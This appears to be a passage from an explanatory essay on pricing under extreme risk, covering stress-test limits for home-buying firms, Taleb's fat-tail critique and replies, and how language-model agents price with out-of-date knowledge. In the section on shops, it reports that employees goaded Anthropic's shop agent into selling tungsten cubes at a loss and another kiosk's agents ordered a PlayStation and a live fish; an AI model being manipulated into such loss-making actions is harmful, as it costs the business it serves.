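In March 2026, American regulators also proposed a new version of the Basel rules for trading risk, which would replace VaR with expected shortfall (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*). Banks would use a standard formula except on trading desks where supervisors had approved the bank's own model, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Gayed (2026) reported in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Fed has scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December.

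### What an automated pricing system should do with the result

Frame and colleagues write that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have responded to a bad stress test result by shrinking their business, raising their guarantee fees or raising more capital. An automated house buyer has much the same options.

Suppose an iBuyer pays $300,000 for a house and expects to sell it for $315,000 with $10,000 in costs, leaving a profit of $5,000. In its stress scenario, the house sells for 10% less than expected, and a slower sale raises costs to $13,500. The company then loses $30,000 on the house. Opendoor wrote down its homes by about 10% in 2022, so this scenario is not extreme.

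If the company can afford to lose $60 million, it should own no more than 2,000 such houses. The limit has to include houses the company has agreed to buy, or the company will repeat OFHEO's mistake of leaving out new business. On these figures, the 9,790 homes Zillow owned in September 2021 would have put about $290 million at risk, and the 8,000 or so still under contract another $240 million.

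The result should affect the margin too, but by much less than $30,000. The company needs $30,000 of capital behind each house for about three months. If its investors want a return of 12% a year, that capital costs $900 per house, which the company can subtract from its bid. Subtracting the whole stress loss would drive away nearly every seller.

The company should not simply average the scenario into its forecast. A bank did this in 2005, when it gave a damaging fall in house prices a 5% chance. If the company gave its scenario the same chance, its expected profit would fall from $5,000 to $3,250. Every purchase would still look profitable, so the system would keep buying without limit.

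When the company reaches the limit, its system should stop buying, even if the pricing model still predicts a profit. The company needs to update its loss estimates regularly, but it should not make the scenario milder after a good year. It also has to set the limit before the market falls, because it can't quickly sell the houses it already owns. Raising capital in a hurry is also risky. Frame and colleagues warn that forcing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to do so would have reduced mortgage lending and might have deepened the crisis.

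## Are the worst market changes beyond statistical models?

A limit based on a stress scenario protects a firm only from events about as bad as the scenario. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, argues that nobody can reliably say how bad the worst events will be or how often they will happen. His book *The Black Swan* (2007) is named after the black swans that Europeans found in Australia, having thought all swans were white. Its prologue defines a Black Swan as an event with an extreme impact that nothing in the past convincingly points to and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable.

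Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, turns this into an argument against using models for certain decisions:

1. Rare extremes dominate some quantities, including market losses.
2. Samples of realistic size cannot reveal how likely those extremes are.
3. Some decisions depend heavily on how large the extremes turn out to be.
4. People should therefore not base those decisions on statistical models.

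### When one loss outweighs all the others

If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely each is about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined fortune of $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses these examples to distinguish thin-tailed quantities, such as height, from heavy-tailed ones, such as wealth. The heaviest tails follow a power law:

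P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x above the minimum m

The smaller α is, the larger the extremes are.

Suppose a firm's losses follow this law, with a minimum of $1,000 and α = 1.25. The true average loss is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $5,000. Only one loss in 316 exceeds $100,000, but these losses account for 32% of the true average. A sample of 100 losses has a 73% chance of containing none of them, in which case its average is typically about $3,400. If one of the 100 losses is $1 million, the average jumps to about $13,400, and that loss makes up three-quarters of the total.

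Taleb looked for similar dominance in daily market prices. For each market, he calculated how much of the kurtosis, which is based on the fourth power of each price change, came from the single largest day. With 10,000 days of normally distributed data, the share should be about 0.6%. It was 94% for silver and 79% for both crude oil and the S&P 500 share index, but only 4% for gold and 2% for wheat. This is strong evidence against the normal distribution, but the fourth power exaggerates the dominance, because a move 20 times the usual size counts 160,000 times as much.

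### Thirty years without a disaster

Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describes a friend who bought a package of subprime loans because 30 years of history showed that the trade was safe. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of 30 years without one is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 event-free years are not enough to rule out a disaster that happens roughly once a decade. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1% would take about 300 event-free years.

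If the trade earns 1% in a normal year, loses 30% in a disaster year, and has a 5% chance of disaster each year, it loses 0.55% a year on average. It still has a 21% chance of going 30 years without a loss. Putting thousands of loans in the package hardly improves the evidence, because they all depend on the same national housing market.

The calculation favors the seller because it assumes that the probability of disaster never changes. Taleb adds that firms destroyed by a disaster often vanish from the records, which makes the past look safer than it was. The book's *Glossary* also notes that analysts need data to find out which distribution applies, but need to know the distribution to judge whether they have enough data.

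The size of a disaster is as hard to estimate as its probability. In Taleb's data on 43 economic variables, falls of more than 5 times the average move averaged 6.7 times that move. Falls of more than 10 times averaged 14.7 times, and falls of more than 20 times, of which there were only 11, averaged 38.8 times. A firm can therefore predict a crisis and still be ruined by it. According to Taleb, the investment bank Morgan Stanley foresaw a credit crisis but needed rescuing because it underestimated the damage.

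### Decisions that depend on the extremes

Someone who bets $100 that oil will stay above zero loses $100 whether it settles at −$1 or −$37. Someone who owns a future for 1,000 barrels loses $36,000 more at −$37 than at −$1. Taleb calls the bet's payoff simple and the future's payoff complex, and combines this distinction with the two kinds of tail.

| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
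| Thin tails | Models are very reliable | Models mostly work |
| Heavy or unknown tails | Errors in the tails do little harm | The "fourth quadrant": avoid relying on models |

Taleb prefers no model to a bad one in the fourth quadrant, because a precise risk figure encourages people to take more risk even when they know the figure is unreliable. Lenders, option sellers and anyone who buys houses with borrowed money are in this quadrant, while a shop that prices thousands of small items is mostly outside it because no single sale can ruin the shop.

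### The 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007, David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, explained why one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% since the start of the year. He blamed market moves of 25 standard deviations on several consecutive days. A commentator took this to mean events that happen once in 100,000 years. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses should occur under a normal distribution.

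| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

"How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?" compares the odds of a single 25-standard-deviation loss to those of winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row, and suggests that incompetence explains such a loss better than bad luck does.

Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed alternative to the normal distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations should come about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails in a footnote, saying that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would make no practical difference, but the increase here is much larger than that.

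Even that distribution makes several such days in a row practically impossible if the days are independent. A regime shift in volatility is the more likely explanation. If the true standard deviation had risen tenfold, a loss of 25 old standard deviations would be only 2.5 new ones.

Large losses tend to come in runs. *Critical Market Crashes* lists the 14 largest falls in the Dow Jones share index in the twentieth century, and nine of them lasted four days or more. In October 1987, the index lost 10.4% over three days before falling 22.6% on the fourth. A system that cut its holdings after the first losses would have avoided most of that crash, though it would also have sold during many smaller falls that soon ended. It would have had no chance to cut its holdings of the May oil contract in April 2020, which crashed in a single trading day.

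### The statisticians' replies

*The American Statistician* published several responses to Taleb's *The Black Swan* in 2007, and MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* reprints extracts. In one, Lund agreed that extremes often matter more than averages, but questioned Taleb's example of the largest casino losses in Las Vegas, which had nothing to do with gambling and included one from the kidnapping of an owner's daughter. Lund asked what the model was supposed to cover, since nobody expects a model of gambling to predict kidnappings. A defender of Taleb could answer that the casino loses the money anyway, so a reserve based only on gambling odds is too small.

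Brown, a friend of Taleb's, judged him "maybe 20 percent wrong", but on issues central to statistics, and accused him of ignoring entire subfields. Westfall and Hilbe, editors of the journal, recommended the book for its ideas but complained that Taleb judged all statisticians by a small, biased sample. Taleb replied in the same issue that he criticised statistics only in a narrow set of circumstances where errors about extremes have large consequences. That claim is much easier to defend than the book's description of the bell curve as a "Great Intellectual Fraud".

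An actuary in *Forecasting & Futurism* (2009) proposed that the profession treat Taleb's attack as a challenge to improve its work. One possible improvement is extreme value theory, which fits a distribution to only the largest observations and uses it to estimate the chance of even larger ones. Downey (2023), in *Taming Black Swans*, likewise argues that statistical tools can identify long tails and improve predictions of rare events.

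Taleb objected in 2008 that small errors in α cause enormous errors in the estimated losses. In his 2020 book, he concedes that an estimate of α can give a much better figure for the average than the sample average does. In the earlier example, an analyst with 100 losses would estimate α with a standard error of about 0.125. An estimate one standard error too low implies an average loss of $9,000, and an estimate one standard error too high implies $3,700. With 10,000 losses, the range narrows to between $4,800 and $5,200.

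The method is therefore useful for a firm with thousands of comparable losses, but of little use to a home-buying company that has been through only one national downturn. No amount of data helps if the next large loss comes from a different distribution.

Another approach avoids choosing a distribution. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) uses an inequality to set a maximum probability for a crash, and applies it to the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, when daily returns had a standard deviation of 1.187%. The simplest such limit is Cantelli's inequality, which states that a fall of at least k standard deviations below the average has a probability of at most 1/(1 + k²). For a 15% fall, the maximum is 0.62% a day, or about three crashes every two years. The limit holds if the standard deviation is right, but it is far too loose to guide most decisions.

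### Scenarios without probabilities

A firm can also use stress tests to prepare for a severe scenario without estimating its probability. Taleb calls stress testing a "sucker's method", because most scenarios copy the past and crises have no typical size. In his 2020 book, he compares basing scenarios on the past to building levees to withstand the worst flood on record. That flood broke the previous record, so levees built earlier by the same rule would have been too low.

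The objection applies to tests like the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose scenario copied a regional crash. It is weaker against a reverse stress test, which does not rely on a typical crisis. Taleb himself argues that people can measure how fragile something is even when they cannot estimate the probabilities, and a reverse stress test is one way to measure this.

### Limiting exposure

Taleb mainly advises firms to limit what they can lose instead of trying to forecast better, for example by buying insurance, borrowing less or keeping spare capital. For investors he suggests a "barbell", which *Book Review* quotes as putting 85% to 90% of a portfolio in extremely safe assets such as Treasury bills. The rest goes into speculative bets, which can therefore lose at most 10% to 15% of the portfolio.

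A hard cap would sharply limit how many houses a company could own. The company in the stress-test example could absorb $60 million in losses and own 2,000 houses at $300,000 each. If resale prices were 25% below forecast instead of the scenario's 10%, it would lose about $77,000 a house, or $155 million in total. To keep losses within $60 million whatever happened to prices, it could own only about 200 houses, even ignoring selling costs. It could instead pay lenders or insurers to take losses beyond a fixed amount, but a fair price for that protection depends on the same unknown probabilities.

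Advisor Perspectives (2024) accepts that most distributions have heavy tails, but calls Taleb's claim that almost everyone underestimates extreme events highly debatable and almost impossible to test. Thirty years of records may be too little data to prove either that crashes are rare or that protection against them is cheap. The case for limiting exposure is stronger because it depends mainly on how large a loss the firm can survive.

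### Unforeseeable, or given too little weight?

By Taleb's definition, the main shocks to the pricing models in house lending, oil and air travel were not Black Swans. In 2005, a bank had already modelled falling house prices. Seventeen days before oil prices turned negative, the exchange announced that it was preparing for negative prices. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 had given airlines good reason to expect another. Taleb wrote that even the banking collapse was no Black Swan to someone who looked closely at the forecasting methods. These events better fit his category of Gray Swans, which people can partly anticipate but whose probability and size they cannot calculate precisely.

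Taleb's side can fairly reply that people can find a warning for almost anything afterwards. Makridakis and Taleb (2009) ask who had predicted the subprime crisis and earlier disasters. A fair test would also count the warnings that were not followed by a disaster. The oil notice does well by this standard because it was specific and came from the exchange. The pandemic warnings do less well, since none of the earlier pandemics had come close to grounding the world's airlines.

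Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that such disasters can happen even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely or how costly an event is. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish that misjudgement caused these losses. But it fits the cases of the bank that gave its "meltdown" only a 5% chance and the broker that put off its software changes.

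Taleb also argues that a Black Swan depends on the observer. Thanksgiving surprises a turkey fed for 1,000 days, but it doesn't surprise the butcher. This matters for automated systems because an event can be familiar to a firm's staff but impossible in its software, as negative oil prices were at Interactive Brokers.

If the problem is that models give too little weight to foreseeable events, model builders should list the severe events that someone has good reason to expect and check that every formula and program can handle them. This can take little work, as the broker's two-day repair showed. A list can't cover events that no one could foresee, so if those are the problem, the firm has to own less or borrow less, which costs it money every year.

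In all three cases, people had good reason to think the event was possible, but its size was much harder to foresee. The bank's worst scenario assumed a far smaller fall in house prices than the one that occurred, and the exchange prepared for negative oil prices but did not predict how far below zero they would go. A list of severe events would have exposed the assumption that prices cannot go below zero, but only a limit on exposure would have protected a trader from such a large fall.

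## Do language-model agents price with out-of-date knowledge?

Analysts often fit a pricing model to records that contain no crash. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include accounts of famous crashes. But a model's training text ends at some date, so its figures for mortgage rates, fuel prices or tax rules may be old. Agents, which are language models that can also use tools, for example to search the web, email suppliers or place orders, may therefore price with old figures. By mid-2026, agents routinely traded with real money in public markets, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026).

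### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Knowledge thins out before that date, because people write about an event for years afterwards and recent events have had little time to be covered. Older text also outnumbers newer text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose data run to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

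In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared how well models predict versions of the same documents from different dates. The date of the version a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for that source. These cutoffs often differed drastically from the ones the models' makers reported. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data run to December 2023, and found an effective cutoff of May 2019.

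Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure language models' financial knowledge month by month in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about the prices, policies and business news of each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Guessing scores 25%. For each model, they fit the monthly scores with a line that starts high, slopes down and ends low, and report the first month at the low level.

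| Model | Released | Maker's stated cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

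The makers' stated cutoff dates were fairly good guides for these models, though GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge seemed to extend past its stated date. But accuracy can decline gradually. Haiku 5.5's began to slip in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. Google also gives a cutoff of January 2025 for some subjects in Gemini 3.8 Flash, 14 months before the model's general cutoff. Knowledge is patchy even for well-covered months. Haiku 4.5 scored 37% on questions about January 2025, which a model could achieve by knowing one answer in six and guessing the rest.

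### Not knowing that something has changed

Suppose diesel has doubled in price since an agent's training cutoff, and a used-car dealer asks the agent to price a diesel van. The agent will use the old fuel price unless something signals that it is out of date.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which figures they know. The questions covered 2,226 American interest rates, inflation figures, share prices and central-bank decisions from 1999 to 2026. Each possible answer appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but until early 2023 the model still chose "I know this value" at more than half its earlier rate. An agent built on it would have had little reason to look up the figures it claimed to know.

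GPT-5 was underconfident instead. It picked the right value for 76% of the facts that simple rules could not guess, but chose "I know this value" only 38% of the time. This error is safer for an agent that can search, because it should lead to needless searches rather than stale prices.

A model's knowledge also ends at different dates for different subjects. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found signs of memorised outcomes in the same Llama model's forecasts about companies, and these signs disappeared only after its official cutoff of December 2023.

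### Not looking it up

One search would give the agent the new diesel price. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) studied whether agents make such searches without being told to. They compiled a list of 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all eight models in the study. They tested each model on up to 200 events of each kind.

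For each event they wrote a direct question and an indirect request. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had died in March, for example, so the question was whether he was alive. The request, which did not name him, was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book. A model failed the request if it recommended Hoare. The table shows the share of correct answers about deaths when the models used their makers' own search tools.

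| Model | Asked directly, high effort | Not asked, low effort | Not asked, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92% |

The models could nearly always find the death but often didn't look for it. In a version with one shared search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search for 23% of the indirect requests about deaths, even at high effort. These gaps are probably larger than in everyday use, because the study kept only requests for which the model had recommended the dead person in all three trials without search. Newer models may also search more readily.

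The typical gap at high effort was 27.5 points for deaths and 15 for departures from office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more often because offices change hands routinely. If so, agents may be quite good at checking fuel prices, which everyone knows can change, but worse at checking a tax rule that had stayed the same for 20 years.

The wording of the request matters too, and a request such as "Price this van" contains no clue that the answer depends on recent information. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of questions about news from after their cutoffs, while Mistral Small searched on 20%. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, the first two scored about 0.84 when the question contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent",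 and about 0.58 when it did not.

### Looking it up and keeping the old figure

On 8 August 2026, a researcher asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, including 52 figures from company filings. Given the same search results, Luna and six set-ups of openly available models answered 86% to 95% of plain questions correctly. Answers based only on the short extracts in the search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

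If one price in ten has changed since the cutoff and an agent uses the old figure for 6.4% of those, about 6 of every 1,000 prices would be out of date. A shop could tolerate that, but one such error on a house could cost an iBuyer its profit on several others.

The comparison does not prove that reading the page prevents errors, since models may skip the page on particular kinds of question. A second test is better evidence. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, but none when Walters and colleagues gave it the page. The much smaller Qwen3 8B improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8.

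They also examined how strongly each layer of the network favoured a footballer's old and new clubs. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, some of the upper layers favoured the new club, but the last few favoured the old one. The prompt contained a false statement naming the old club, so the result does not isolate what the model learned in training.

An agent's own records can cause the same error. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that models answer with an old value even when the update is in the same conversation or log. Part of the reason is attention, the mechanism that weights each piece of earlier text. If an agent's log holds nine old prices and one current price, and all ten are weighted equally, the old prices get 90% of the weight.

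*STALE* (2026) tested agents whose stored notes had become invalid. Models could identify an outdated note when asked about it, but still complied with requests that assumed it was true. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the cases correctly in May 2026.

### Why tests on the past mislead

An analyst might test how an agent would handle a crash by having it trade through a past one. But if the agent's model was trained on text written after that crash, the agent may reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

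Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They compared the middle of 2021 with the second half of 2024 because the market rose 13% to 14% in both periods. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because one period may have been easier to trade than the other. But the agents also ignored evidence, leaving 69% to 82% of their predictions unchanged when the researchers altered the news, prices and company figures they supplied.

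Memorised results do not always improve forecasts. In *FinCutBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol could state a company's quarterly earnings per share to within 5 cents or 10% in 87% of cases when the results came out before its knowledge began to thin, but in only 31% when they came out after its knowledge ended. Yet when it forecast the same earnings from documents available at the time, its errors grew no more between the two periods than those of an older control model. When four models ranked American shares and funds by expected return, however, their average performance fell sharply compared with the control, though for three of them the later period was only three months long.

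Testing an agent on past data also hides stale knowledge. An agent replaying 2021 has extensive training data about that year, including what people wrote about it later, whereas an agent working today has little about the past few months.

Telling a model to answer as of a past date doesn't solve the problem of leakage from later data. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes the stricter approach of training separate models only on text from before a fixed date. This prevents leakage, but the models are small, and Qian and colleagues found that their accuracy on financial facts was near chance even for years before the cutoff.

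In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) instead weaken the influence of memorised outcomes while the model answers. For eleven models, this raised the correlation between rankings on old data and rankings on post-cutoff data from 0.78 to 0.85.

The cleanest remaining option is an out-of-time test, which uses data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, about six months of such data existed by early December 2026, and few markets go through both a boom and a slump in that time.

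### Shops and trading accounts

Live tests avoid leakage, but in most of them, other weaknesses hurt the agents' results more than outdated knowledge did. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its partner Andon Labs let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop for about a month. The agent could search the web, but it lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* attributes the losses to discounts as well as below-cost sales. Anthropic says employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, so these losses came from persuasion rather than a change in the market.

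The shop made money in a second phase, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits to better models and tools. Newer models also have more recent knowledge, but customers could still manipulate the agent. Futurism reports that another kiosk, in a newspaper's offices, started with $1,000 and went broke after its agents ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Those orders would have been bad judgement even with up-to-date knowledge.

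Simulated shops allow longer tests. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that agents running a vending machine often did worse over time because they lost track of simple tasks. Its successor simulates a year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on the newer test, with an average final balance of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

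Conditions change during that simulated year in ways that a shopkeeper of any period would face, so the test provides little evidence about stale knowledge. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent stocks 20 machines from a shared warehouse, four of five agents did worse than simple stocking rules in October 2026. The task depends mostly on getting goods to the right machine in time, so poor planning is again the more likely cause.

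*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* studied two groups of trading agents. In February and March 2026, 3,505 agents built on the model Qwen3-235B traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. From June to August, a second group traded mostly with pretend money at live prices. The paper found that neither group could predict which way prices would move, and that the second group lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders. Current prices were not enough to make the agents good traders, but the study did not test whether outdated knowledge contributed.

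*When Agents Trade* (2025) ran agents live on shares and cryptocurrencies and found that an agent's design affected its results more than its language model did. If outdated knowledge were the main cause of losses, changing the model, and with it the knowledge cutoff, should have mattered more. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models, but only over 50 trading days between August and October 2025, which is too short a period to separate skill from luck.

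### What keeps an agent's knowledge current

Web search works well for widely reported figures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four agents with web search estimate 16 American economic indicators every hour before their official release. Over six months, the agents were about as accurate overall as professional forecasters, and GPT-5 tied with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The researchers found no evidence that the agents copied that consensus. Less prominent facts are harder to find, because outdated pages can rank above fresh ones, as *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) notes.

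With a live data feed, the agent doesn't have to decide whether to search. The dealer's software can include today's diesel price in every request, much as Walters and colleagues gave Gemma the right page. But someone has to choose what goes into the feed, and it won't include a rule that nobody expected to change.

Telling models to check a passage's reliability can make their answers less accurate. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models passages containing a planted false answer and told them to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or decline. Compared with a prompt that let the models use their own knowledge, this raised the share of false answers about events before the cutoff from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1 and from 34% to 87% for o4-mini. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer.

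The instruction to give the passage priority caused part of the problem. Another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, restored at least 82% of the correct answers that had been lost. But that prompt is unsuitable for a price that has changed since the cutoff, because the model's own figure is wrong. The right source to trust depends on whether the fact has changed, and the agent lacks that information.

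Phukan and colleagues expect that telling an agent to verify everything its answer relies on would help, but would take a lot of work. The agent would have to list its unstated assumptions, check each one, and repeat this for every replacement it considered.

Retraining moves a model's knowledge cutoff forward, but that knowledge soon starts to go out of date again. GPT-6 Astra's financial knowledge was about three months old when OpenAI released it. Major updates are rare, partly because adding new data can damage what a model learned earlier, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025). Li, Zeng and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained two small models on share data from 2020 to 2022. Average accuracy on that period rose from about 53% to 74%, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Updating simpler pricing models quickly carries the same risk.

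Newer training data can still make searches more useful. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks, during a drought, where to go on safari. An agent can confirm that a reserve is open and recommend it without finding out that the animals have left. An agent whose model was trained on data about the drought would have reason to check whether the animals were still there.

A model's assumptions about normal conditions are the hardest thing to update. An agent with a live feed may quote a mortgage rate of 6.4% correctly but treat it as a temporary rise from 3%, expect house prices to recover and bid too much. The closest evidence comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who gave models a new current year. When asked for the year, the models gave the new one 94.6% of the time, but when they had to continue phrases such as "In 2025 there", their choice between "was" and "will"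 matched it only 1.7% of the time. Choosing a verb tense is very different from pricing a house, and most of the models were small, but the study shows that a new fact in the prompt can leave older associations in place.

Similarly, the dealer's agent may have today's diesel price but still value the van as buyers did when fuel was cheap. Like any pricing model after a concept shift, it needs data on recent sales to correct the error.
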